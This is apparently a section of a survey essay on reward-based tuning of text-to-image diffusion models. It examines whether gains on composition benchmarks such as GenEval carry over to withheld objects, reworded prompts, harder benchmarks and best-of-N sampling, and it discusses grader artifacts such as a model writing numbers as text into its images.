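Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, tuned four copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on a single prompt. The prompts asked for a green rabbit, a dog on the moon, a cat with a dog, and four wolves in a park. The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on human judgments of pictures, so this was preference tuning. For the test, they swapped one noun in each prompt and asked for a green cat, a lion on the moon, a cat and a cup, and four birds in the park.

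The tuned models' pictures fit several of these prompts better than the base model's did, but the evidence is a page of sample images without scores. The test also lacks a control, such as asking for a white cat. A model that had learned to paint animals green would pass the green cat test but fail this one.

Fan and colleagues checked how well ImageReward agreed with people on simple compositions. Given two pictures for the same prompt, it picked the one people judged better 86% of the time for colors, 80% for locations and for combinations of objects, and 74% for counts. On complex prompts from real users this fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A preference reward can therefore carry some information about composition, but it seems to carry less for complex prompts.

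Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The method treats each denoising step as a decision that the reward can reinforce. They used it to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 common animals, with an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings as the reward. The score rose for 38 other animals and, to a lesser extent, for 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and chairs.

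Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported numerical results for the same kind of test in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Their method, AlignProp, sends the reward model's gradient back through the denoising steps, so the generator learns directly which changes to a picture would raise its score. They compared it with DDPO and with reward-weighted regression (RWR), which trains on the model's own pictures and gives more weight to those that scored well. One experiment used the aesthetic score and withheld some animals, and the other used HPS v2, a preference model that also takes the prompt as input, and withheld a random 800 of 3,200 prompts.

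| Method | Aesthetic gain, tuning animals | Aesthetic gain, new animals | HPS v2 gain, tuning prompts | HPS v2 gain, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DDPO | 1.45 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| AlignProp | 3.21 | 3.07 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

AlignProp kept 96% of its aesthetic gain on new animals, but the aesthetic predictor scores only the picture, not whether it matches the prompt. A beautiful cat scores just as well when the prompt says "capybara". Black and colleagues found that tuning on this reward turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, and a change of style like that works for any animal.

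A model could pass the aesthetic test while ignoring the prompt. An early version of AlignProp sent gradients through every denoising step, and within two passes through the data the model collapsed and produced the same image for every prompt. If that image were pretty, the model would score equally high on familiar and new animals, which would look like perfect transfer. Prabhudesai and colleagues fixed the collapse by randomly varying how many steps the gradient passes through.

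The HPS v2 result is slightly better evidence, since that scorer can penalize a picture that doesn't match its prompt. But its score still combines fit to the prompt with appearance, and a random split barely tests new combinations. When people compared AlignProp's pictures with the base model's, they preferred AlignProp's 79% of the time for image quality and 66% for consistency with the text. So the tuning probably improved fit to the prompt, but it improved the look of the pictures more.

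*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) tuned on the aesthetic score and then graded the results with other reward models. Its test prompts, none of which were used in tuning, included new animals and DPOK's prompts for a green rabbit, four wolves, a cat and a dog, and a dog on the moon. Using other reward models makes it harder for a model to do well by overfitting to one scorer, but a second preference scorer doesn't check composition either.

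### From 45 animals to 500 complex prompts

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a larger jump in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 45 simple animal prompts and tested it on 500 complex ones, such as "a panda riding a motorcycle". Their method, TailorPO, is a version of DPO that compares pairs of half-finished pictures. A scorer determines which picture in each pair is preferred, and they tuned a separate model for each scorer. The "compressibility" score is the negative of the picture's file size, so smaller files score higher.

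| Scorer used for tuning and testing | Base, animals | Tuned, animals | Base, complex | Tuned, complex | Part of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 6.66 | 5.69 | 6.26 | 66% |
| ImageReward | 0.65 | 1.20 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 27% |
| HPSv2 | 27.51 | 28.37 | 25.79 | 26.64 | 99% |
| PickScore | 20.20 | 20.34 | 17.74 | 17.85 | 79% |
| Compressibility | −105.51 | −6.71 | −98.95 | −7.32 | 93% |

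Every score rose on the complex prompts, so the training generalized in some way, but not necessarily by teaching the model to combine concepts. The score in the last row rose because the files got smaller, and Black and colleagues had already found that DDPO lowers file size by removing backgrounds and smoothing what remains. This works as well on a panda with a motorcycle as on a panda alone.

ImageReward kept the smallest share of its gain. HPSv2 and PickScore kept far more, though all three take the prompt into account, so the difficulty of carrying over what was learned on simple prompts to complicated ones doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. A variant of TailorPO that used the scorer's gradient to improve the preferred pictures kept 48% of its ImageReward gain, up from 27%. The table doesn't include a grader that checks whether the panda is actually on the motorcycle.

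### A dolphin riding a bike

Black and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to testing composition. They paired each of the 45 animals with each of three activities ("riding a bike", "playing chess" and "washing dishes"), for a total of 135 prompts. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each generated picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This is reward tuning, but the feedback comes from an AI model's descriptions rather than human preferences.

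The base model never produced a correct picture for some of the prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". Such a prompt can't reinforce correct pictures by itself, for the reasons given in Section 4. Yet the dolphin pictures improved during tuning, so Black and colleagues concluded that the model must have carried over what it learned from other prompts.

A later experiment supports them. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran DDPO on the dolphin prompt alone, with ImageReward as the reward. The pictures changed in style but did not gain a bicycle. This is what we would expect if the other 134 prompts had taught Black and colleagues' model to put animals on bikes, though it isn't a perfect control because the two experiments used different rewards and versions of Stable Diffusion.

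More varied samples can also help, without transfer. Chae and colleagues increased the variety by starting each picture with very weak guidance and randomly emphasizing words in the prompt, such as "bike". Some pictures then contained a bicycle, and tuning on the single prompt began to work.

The dolphin prompt was in the tuning set, so this wasn't a test on withheld prompts. It is still the most interesting result in the early papers, because success on some combinations apparently made another one possible. The 45-by-3 grid was ideal for testing withheld combinations. Black and colleagues could have left the dolphin on a bike out of tuning while keeping dolphins playing chess and other animals on bikes. Instead they tested new animals ("a capybara washing dishes") and new activities ("a duck taking an exam"), and showed sample pictures of the results without composition scores.

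When the image model was tuned on prompts of the form "n animals", it learned to write the number into the picture, and LLaVA, which graded the pictures, gave credit for the text. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". This trick could generalize well to new animals and new numbers, as long as LLaVA did the grading.

### What Flow-GRPO practiced

Liu and colleagues made their tuning prompts with GenEval's scripts, which fill the templates with random objects, colors, numbers and positions. They included more prompts for the tasks that the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, did poorly on. Out of every 17 tuning prompts, about seven were for position, five for counting, three for attribute binding (two objects, each with its own color), one for the color of a single object and one for a plain pair of objects. None asked for just a single object.

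A picture gets partial credit if the number of objects is close, or if the number is right but the color or position is wrong (Section 1). Partial credit matters because the base model got positions right only 24% of the time. Even for a hard prompt, a group of 24 pictures, the size Liu and colleagues used, would usually contain some better and some worse attempts.

They removed the test prompts from the tuning set and treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt. This filter doesn't withhold pairs of concepts (see Section 2). GenEval's scripts combine 80 objects with ten colors, excluding gray, for a total of 800 color-object pairs. If the tuning set had 50,000 prompts, for example, the attribute-binding prompts alone would include each pair about 22 times. The rise from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval was therefore measured on a random split, as defined in Section 2.

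Liu and colleagues also tuned a model on only 60 of the 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20. This table compares that test with the ordinary GenEval result, for which tuning could use all 80 classes.

| Task | Base, all classes | Tuned, all classes | Error removed | Base, 20 withheld classes | Tuned, 20 withheld classes | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% |
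| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 95% | 0.73 | 0.94 | 78% |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Colors | 0.81 | 0.92 | 58% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 77% |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.26 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 71% | 0.47 | 0.77 | 57% |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 72% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the withheld classes. The base model scored almost the same on both sets overall, so the withheld classes weren't especially easy or hard. The most impressive case is position, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.84 on objects not mentioned in the tuning data. What the model learned about "left of" and "above" was therefore mostly not specific to particular objects.

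Position errors fell less on withheld classes, however. Tuning left 22% of them there, compared with 1% when all classes were available. Color showed the opposite pattern, but the two columns come from different tuning runs and test prompts, and the base score for color was already high in both. Also testing the 60-class model on new prompts about its own 60 classes would give a cleaner comparison within one run. Four runs, each withholding a different 20 classes, would test every class once as a withheld class, like the rotating diagonal in Section 2.

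In Section 1's terms, this tests new atoms in a familiar pattern. That is arguably harder than recombining practiced atoms, so success is encouraging, but the test doesn't isolate recombination. The objects were also withheld only from fine-tuning, and the detector that supplied the reward could recognize all 80 classes. If the model learned to draw objects in a way that the detector recognizes easily, as Section 3 suggested, that tendency could carry over to the withheld classes and explain part of the gain.

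The supervised tuning in *Separate-and-Enhance* removed about 11% of errors both on pairs of withheld concepts and on pairs of familiar ones. Flow-GRPO lost some of its advantage on withheld objects but still removed a far larger share of the errors. The base models, tests and prompts differ too much to attribute the larger reduction to the reward.

### Counting past four

GenEval's prompts specify two, three or four objects. When Liu and colleagues tested prompts for five or six, the base model succeeded 13% of the time and the tuned model 48%. Tuning removed 40% of the base model's errors on these new numbers, compared with 90% on the familiar ones. The difference is less clear in percentage points, where the gains were 35 and 45.

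Part of that difference comes from the low starting point, which Section 4's odds baseline takes into account. On familiar numbers the score rose from 0.50 to 0.95, which multiplies the odds of success by 19. The same factor would raise 13% to 74%. The actual 48% corresponds to a factor of only about 6, so the tuning really was less effective on five and six objects. (For withheld objects, the same calculation on the overall scores predicts about 95%, compared with the actual 90%.)

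Still, nearly half right is a lot for numbers that the tuning never used. The model may have become better at linking number words to how many things it draws. It may also have learned something simpler, such as spacing objects out so that they don't merge or hide each other. Spacing would help with five giraffes as well as three, and would make them easier for a detector to count. Checking how often the model draws four objects when asked for five would help separate these explanations, because a model that spaces objects well but has learned to stop at four would often make that mistake.

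Liu and colleagues also tuned a model to render text in images, using prompts that ask for a sign with certain words on it. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Test accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, which cut the error by 80%. This is a limited test of recombination, because each test string arranges familiar letters in a new way, but many of the words probably appeared in tuning, and every prompt was about a sign.

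### Different prompts and different graders

Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-tuned model, without further tuning, on T2I-CompBench++. This extended version of T2I-CompBench has objects and relations that differ substantially from GenEval's.

| Category | Base | Tuned | Gain | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial relations | 0.285 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 36% |
| Numeracy | 0.593 | 0.675 | 0.083 | 20% |
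| Color | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.039 | 19% |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.073 | 12% |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.046 | 11% |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 | −4% |

The model improved mainly on the skills it practiced. Position prompts made up about 41% of the tuning set, and two-dimensional relations such as left and right improved most, followed by numbers and colors, which the model also practiced. GenEval has no textures, and the texture score fell by 0.01, which may be noise.

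Two rows suggest that the tuning taught something broader. GenEval doesn't test depth relations, such as "behind", or shapes, but both categories improved. The model may have become better at including every object that the prompt mentions, which would help with almost any relation or attribute. But if that were the only reason, we would expect texture to benefit too.

The last column needs careful reading because not all of these scores are shares of correct pictures. The clearest case is non-spatial relations, where all four models with a score, including the tuned one, fell between 0.312 and 0.320. The grader barely separates them, and a perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target, so the 1% reflects the grader more than the model.

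The 2D score is more trustworthy, but like the reward, it comes from a detector. T2I-CompBench grades color with a model that answers questions about the picture. That score also rose, so the improvement can't come only from pictures that suit detectors.

Even in the best category, tuning removed only 36% of the remaining error, compared with 99% for position on GenEval. That drop is much larger than the one caused by withholding 20 classes. The vocabulary, wording and grader all changed at once, so we can't tell which of them was responsible. The next section covers Flow-GRPO models' scores on the harder GenEval 2.

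### Two models with the same score

Flow-GRPO reached the same GenEval score with and without the KL penalty (Section 1). Liu and colleagues also compared the two tuned models on DrawBench, whose prompts don't resemble GenEval's templates. DeQA, the image-quality measure from Section 1, reflects distortions and damaged textures.

| Model | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
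|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Tuned without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Tuned with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |

Without the penalty, the model did very well on GenEval, the task it was tuned on, but every other score got worse. With the penalty, quality stayed close to the base model's, and ImageReward, a preference score, rose slightly on unrelated prompts, from 0.87 to 1.03. The tuning reward didn't measure human taste, but it may have raised this score because people like pictures that contain what they asked for.

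The penalty slowed training, but Liu and colleagues found that stopping the unpenalized run early did not give equivalent results. They reported the tests on withheld objects and new counts for only one tuned model, so we can't tell from the ablation whether the penalty helps with new combinations. I suspect it would, because the skills needed for an unfamiliar combination come largely from pretraining, and the penalty protects them. But the unpenalized model matched the penalized one exactly on GenEval, so I wouldn't assume it.

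Without the penalty, the version tuned on PickScore kept its image quality, but its pictures converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues didn't report a GenEval score for this model, with or without the penalty. So the most detailed tests on withheld objects and counts cover the rule-based reward, and there is no matching result for human preferences from the same base model.

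### Withholding whole scenes

For UniEvo-VL, Wu, Xing and colleagues used critiques of the model's own pictures, rather than a detector, as feedback on composition. Their scene-level filter, described in Section 2, covers cases that Flow-GRPO's filter missed by checking only for exact prompts and reversed pairs. The average GenEval 2 score rose from 13.3 to 40.4, cutting the error by 31%.

That figure isn't directly comparable to Flow-GRPO's 86%, because GenEval 2 has longer prompts and a different grader, and UniEvo-VL started from a lower score. The result adds evidence that tuning on compositional feedback can produce a large gain on test scenes that are absent from the tuning prompts. It doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar pairs of concepts, because a new scene can be made up entirely of familiar pairs.

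### The sentence that stays the same

When only the objects in a template change, the prompts remain similar in other ways. "A photo of a bench left of a bear" and "a photo of a toaster left of a zebra" have the same grammar and length, and both call for two separate objects in plain view. A tuned model that had learned to put the first noun on the left whenever it saw this sentence pattern would do well on withheld objects but fail on "there is a zebra, and to its left, a toaster".

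The T2I-CompBench++ result makes the extreme version of this unlikely, since the spatial gain survived outside the GenEval templates, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from the new wording. A simple test would be to reword GenEval's prompts in several ways while keeping the objects, the requested arrangement and the grader the same. If the gain on position stayed near 0.75, the template would hardly matter, whereas a drop to 0.30 would mean that much of the apparent skill depends on the phrasing.

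A researcher could also use the same scripts to run the missing test of withheld pairs, by choosing one color for each of the 80 objects and keeping that pair out of every tuning prompt, including prompts that contain a second object. Each object would still appear in nine other colors, and each color with about 70 objects. Comparing this model with one tuned with the 80 pairs included would show how much of the improvement depends on training on them.

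## Tuned image models on harder benchmarks and with repeated sampling

*PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a test close to the rewording test proposed above, using a language model to paraphrase the GenEval prompts without changing their meaning. The score of a Flow-GRPO model fell from 0.92 to 0.81, while untuned Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The tuned model's lead shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, so almost half of it depended on the familiar wording. A model tuned with another method, DiffusionNFT, also lost 0.11.

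These leads only approximate the gains from tuning. The untuned model is listed just as "SD3", so it may not be the exact base model, and a language model that paraphrases a prompt can also add helpful details. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and a harder benchmark changes more than the wording of the prompts.

### From GenEval to GenEval 2

Wang and Ying tested four versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had been tuned on GenEval prompts on all 800 prompts of GenEval 2. They scored the images with Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, using Qwen3-VL-8B to answer the questions. The official Flow-GRPO model, which scores 0.95 on GenEval, scored 0.235 on GenEval 2, compared with 0.180 for the base model.

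Tuning removed 86% of the remaining error on GenEval and about 7% on GenEval 2. The low starting point doesn't explain this. On GenEval, tuning multiplied the odds of success by about 11, and Section 4's baseline would then predict a GenEval 2 score of about 0.71. The actual factor was 1.4. (Soft-TIFA gives partial credit, so its scores aren't success rates and this comparison is rough.)

The two tests differ in at least their vocabulary, number of atoms and grader. The grader is now a VQA model instead of a detector like the one that supplied the reward. Any of these changes could shrink the gain, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

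Changing one thing at a time would help. Grading both models' GenEval pictures with Soft-TIFA would show how much of the gain depends on the detector. Prompts with five to ten atoms, built only from GenEval's objects, colors, numbers and positions, would then isolate the effect of prompt length. Any further loss on the real GenEval 2 prompts would come mostly from the new vocabulary and its interaction with length. Without these tests, a small gain on GenEval 2 is weak evidence that tuning fails on new combinations of familiar concepts, because many of the concepts are also new.

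### Keeping the best of 128 pictures

A user who dislikes the first picture can generate more and keep the best, which is the best-of-N procedure from Section 1. If $r(y_i)$ is the score of picture $i$, the expected result for one prompt is

$$B_N = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r(y_1),\dots,r(y_N))\big]$$

The advantage $A_N$ is the tuned model's $B_N$ minus the base model's, averaged over prompts, so $A_1$ is the ordinary gain. Wang and Ying generated 128 pictures per prompt with each model. For smaller $N$, they averaged the highest score over every set of $N$ pictures from the 128.

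| Model | Guidance | GenEval | GenEval 2, N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.180 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.235 | 0.441 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.428 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| Base | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.358 | 0.468 | 0.561 |
| AWM | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.204 | 0.383 | 0.491 | 0.581 |

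Every tuned model scores higher than its base model with one or eight images per prompt, but lower with 128. Flow-GRPO's lead disappears between 16 and 32 images. On the 2,100 prompts of ConceptMix, it disappears sooner. Flow-GRPO scores 0.455 to its base model's 0.411 with one image, is slightly behind with eight, and trails 0.823 to 0.854 with 128.

The same thing happened with Bagel, which has a different architecture. Tuning it with a related method, UniGRPO, raised its GenEval score from 0.74 to 0.85. On GenEval 2, the tuned model scored higher than the original with one picture, but lower with four (0.406 to 0.419) and with 64 (0.689 to 0.717).

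### Why an average can rise while the best pictures get worse

Suppose we sort all the pictures a model might make for one prompt from worst to best. Let $Q(u)$ be the score of the picture at position $u$, where 0 is the worst and 1 is the best. Generating a picture then amounts to drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and the picture's score is $Q(u)$.

The best of N pictures is the one with the largest $u$. All N draws fall below a given $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the largest has density $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging over prompts and subtracting the base model from the tuned one gives Wang and Ying's identity:

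$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Here $\Delta Q(u)$ is the tuned model's score at position $u$ minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. Every position counts equally with one picture, but with 128 pictures the top 1% of positions gets 72% of the weight and the bottom half gets almost none.

Suppose 5% of the base model's pictures of the green bagel and the metal flamingo score 1 and the rest score 0.2. After tuning, the failures are a little better and score 0.3, but only 1% of pictures score 1. The tuned model is then 0.1 better over the bottom 95% of positions, 0.7 worse over the next 4%, and equal over the top 1%. With one picture, its advantage is

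$$A_1 = 0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.04 \times 0.7 = 0.067$$

With 128 pictures, the bottom 95% has a weight of 0.1%, and the 4% band where the tuned model is worse has a weight of 27%. The tuned model's advantage becomes about −0.19.

| Pictures generated | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Wang and Ying measured $\Delta Q$ on GenEval 2 and found the same pattern, with gains lower down and losses near the top. Because the identity is exact, the measurement restates the reversal in more detail but doesn't explain why tuning made the best images worse.

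The effect of tuning depended on atomicity. At 3 to 4 atoms, all four methods raised the single-picture score substantially, but the advantage largely vanished as N grew. Some of that is probably a ceiling effect, because both models can get a short prompt right with enough attempts. At 9 to 10 atoms, tuning hardly changed the single-picture score, and with 128 pictures all four tuned models did worse than the base model, which a ceiling effect can't explain. The base model could occasionally make a good picture for these long prompts, and it did so less often after tuning on prompts with at most four atoms.

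This partly fits Lambert's elicitation view from Section 1, since tuning made the model more reliable at things it could already do. But if tuning only elicited existing abilities, the model would have kept its rare successes, and it lost some of them.

### Possible artifacts

The main experiment used the same scorer to choose the best picture and to grade it. The picture with the highest of 128 scores tends to be one that the scorer overrates, and a base model with more varied pictures could benefit more from this. Wang and Ying therefore repeated the test with one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, choosing the picture and another, InternVL3.5-8B, grading it. Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard still fell behind the base model at large N, so the result is not specific to one scorer. The two scorers could still share some errors, and people didn't check the pictures.

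Stopping the tuning earlier didn't help either. Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard checkpoints with a GenEval score of 0.88 beat the base model with one image per prompt but fell behind it with only four.

Loss of variety is another plausible cause. The average perceptual difference between two pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.698 to 0.576 after Flow-GRPO tuning. Variety probably matters, but its loss can't be the only cause, because the method described next produced less varied pictures than the base model and still beat it with 128 pictures per prompt.

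### Rewarding the best of a group

Wang and Ying's remedy, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), changes what the tuning rewards. Flow-GRPO aims to raise the average score of a single picture. QUPO aims to raise a weighted sum of best-of-k results:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{T} k^{\alpha} B_k$$

In the main Stable Diffusion experiment, $T = 16$ and $\alpha = -0.5$. The method credits each picture with the average best score of the groups of $k$ pictures that include it, minus the average best score of the groups that don't. Suppose four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With $k = 1$, the third picture gets +0.07, because it scores above the average of the others. With $k = 3$, it gets −0.13, because the best scores in the three groups that include it average 0.87, while the only group without it contains the fourth picture and so has a best score of 1.0. Only the fourth picture gets a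 positive value when $k = 3$, at +0.40.

QUPO beat the base model on GenEval 2 both with one picture (0.229) and with 128 (0.700). Its GenEval score was 0.88, lower than Flow-GRPO's 0.95. On ConceptMix it scored 0.458 with one picture and 0.856 with 128, but the base model scored nearly the same with 128, at 0.854. On Bagel, the scores with 64 pictures were also nearly the same, at 0.718 and 0.717. So with many pictures, QUPO mostly prevents a loss in score and adds little.

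Setting $T = 1$ in the same code removes the emphasis on the best pictures. That version scored 0.207 with one picture and 0.673 with 128, so the reversal came back. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so that step can't be the sole cause of the reversal. Training on the average score appears to be enough to produce it.

There is still a trade-off between the single-picture and 128-picture scores. When Wang and Ying shifted weight toward larger groups while keeping the total fixed, the 128-picture score rose from 0.692 to 0.701, but the single-picture score fell from 0.219 to 0.205.

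### Did preference tuning really transfer better?

Wang and Ying's preference-tuned models, by contrast, kept roughly the same advantage as the number of pictures per prompt rose from one to 128 (Section 1). The tuning used PickScore as the reward and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' requests. The test used a different public prompt set, Parti, and a different preference scorer, HPSv2.

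This could happen even if tuning doesn't improve generalization. If tuning gives every picture nicer lighting and this adds 0.02 to each score, then $\Delta Q$ is 0.02 everywhere and the advantage is 0.02 for every N. A compositional rule can't produce such a uniform shift on prompts where most pictures fail.

The prompts matter too, because an ordinary Parti prompt may not need a one-in-a-hundred success, and losing the rare best images would then make little difference. HPSv2 and PickScore were also both trained on people's choices between pictures, so switching between them changes the grader less than switching from a detector to Soft-TIFA.

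The models tuned with a rule-based reward to render text stayed ahead at every N, even though the test strings averaged 6.1 words, about twice the length of the strings used in tuning. A rule-based reward therefore doesn't always lead to a reversal.

Grading the PickScore-tuned models on GenEval 2 with Soft-TIFA, and the GenEval-tuned models on Parti prompts with HPSv2, could separate the explanations, but Wang and Ying report neither test. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar to the first test for another generator, though only with single-picture scores. Wang, Zang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using six learned rewards and prompts from UniGenBench++, a benchmark of varied prompts.

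| Reward | UniGenBench++ (tuning domain) | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.4 | 48.6 | 62.2 |
| HPSv2 | 57.8 | 44.8 | 58.4 |
| HPSv3 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 58.6 | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.9 | 49.1 | 66.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.9 | 50.1 | 68.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 74.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 |

The PickScore run raised the model's PickScore from 22.70 to 23.78 but lowered all three composition scores. A preference gain can therefore carry over to new prompts even as composition gets worse, so the persistent advantage on Parti prompts is poor evidence of better recombination.

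But the lower rows show that learned rewards can also improve composition. UnifiedReward-Flex is a vision-language model that compares two pictures on fit to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, and adds other criteria when a prompt needs them. Its training used human preference labels and written evaluations from GPT-5.2. A picture's reward depends on how often it wins against the others in its group.

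With this reward, tuning removed 36% of the remaining error on UniGenBench++ and 20% on GenEval. The GenEval gain is more convincing because GenEval uses a detector, while the reward model and the UniGenBench++ grader are both built on Qwen3-VL and may share errors. The gain on T2I-CompBench was only 2.8 points. FLUX.2-klein, a stronger generator, gained 2.2 points on GenEval and 4.9 on T2I-CompBench.

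### Tuning with a check on every atom

CAST, by Yu and Lu, tunes for composition much more directly. An ordinary composition reward averages the atoms into one number, so a picture with the wrong count can get the same reward as one with the wrong position. CAST computes a separate advantage for each atom. It also uses the scorer's attention to find the part of the picture each atom concerns and directs most of the update there. It adds randomness only in the early denoising steps, when the layout takes shape.

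Yu and Lu compared it with Flow-GRPO on two strong generators, using 128 prompts and 2,048 pictures per run. The scores are from GenEval 2, and their level suggests they are averages over atoms rather than over fully correct pictures.

| Method | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.16 | 78.02 |
| Flow-GRPO, aesthetic reward | 81.85 | 77.90 |
| Flow-GRPO, composition reward | 84.54 | 79.59 |
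| CAST | 85.95 | 80.81 |

CAST removed 17% of the remaining error on FLUX.2-dev and 13% on Qwen-Image-2512, about twice as much as Flow-GRPO with the composition reward. Counting improved most, by about 5 points on both generators. When Yu and Lu shuffled which attention map went with which atom, the FLUX.2-dev score fell to 85.00, so matching each atom to its own region helped.

This is a smaller jump than the one from GenEval to GenEval 2. The tuning prompts don't appear in the test, but they follow its structure, and the scorer is the same (Section 3). The results suggest that tuning on 128 compositional prompts can improve performance on other prompts of the same kind, but they don't show what happens with a new template or scorer. The variation Yu and Lu report is across image seeds, so it doesn't include differences between tuning runs.

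They also report that, on 50 hard prompts, CAST's gain over the base model was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's on one generator and 3.07 times on the other. To choose these prompts, they first kept the 100 whose scores varied most between pictures by the untuned FLUX.2-dev, then took the 50 with the lowest averages. The first step removes prompts on which the base model fails every time, so the subset is useful for measuring improved reliability but can't show whether tuning creates an ability the base model lacked.

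### Preference pairs built from swapped attributes

Preference data can also be designed to teach composition. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, built pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as an object's color, each with a matching caption. Some captions swap two attributes, so that "a red ball and a blue cube" becomes "a blue ball and a red cube". Their method, BiDPO, trains the generator to link each picture to its own caption rather than the other. AI models made and filtered the pairs, so the preferences aren't human judgments.

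The gains depended heavily on the test. For Stable Diffusion XL, the T2I-CompBench color score rose from 58.9 to 79.4, while GenEval's score for giving two objects the right colors rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. The tuning data included captions from T2I-CompBench, and the two benchmarks grade colors differently. On GenEval 2, the arithmetic mean rose from 50.1 to 56.7 and the geometric mean from 9.1 to 10.9.

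A reported gain from BiDPO looks like an exception to what Wang and Ying found at high atomicity, but some or all of it could come from a change of grader. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with BiDPO apparently raised its GenEval 2 score from 0 to 14.2 at seven atoms, from 2.0 to 7.0 at nine and from 0 to 3.3 at ten. The base model's scores are all multiples of 2, as they would be if people had marked 50 pictures at each atomicity as right or wrong, but the tuned model's scores aren't. The first set may have come from the human study in *GenEval 2* and the second from Soft-TIFA, which gives partial credit. Running Soft-TIFA on both models would show how much of the gain came from tuning.

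The comparison of training methods is cleaner. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same data lowered the GenEval score from 53.3 to 52.3, while BiDPO raised it to 62.1. The model therefore seems to have learned something from contrasting good examples with a wrong caption or picture that it did not learn from good examples alone.

### DPO against GRPO

In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, reward models and number of generated images. They used Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. They tuned it on 5,600 T2I-CompBench prompts and tested it on that benchmark and on GenEval, whose prompts are shorter and more uniform. The table shows gains over the base model, in points.

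| Reward | GRPO, T2I-CompBench | DPO, T2I-CompBench | GRPO, GenEval | DPO, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 11.9 | 15.3 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| ImageReward | 11.2 | 17.1 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 9.5 | 15.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own graders | 11.5 | 19.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With every reward, DPO did better in the tuning domain and GRPO did better on GenEval. Tong and colleagues conclude that GRPO generalizes better, but the GenEval differences are under 2 points, smaller than many of the grader errors in Section 3. With HPS as the reward and three times as many prompts, DPO did better on GenEval, scoring 79.3 to GRPO's 78.2.

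The drop between the two benchmarks is much larger than the difference between the methods. The individual skills also moved in different directions, which a single overall transfer score would hide. With HPS, DPO raised the score for coloring two objects from 63.5 to 70.3 but lowered counting from 54.4 to 48.1. GRPO left the coloring score almost unchanged and raised counting to 60.6.

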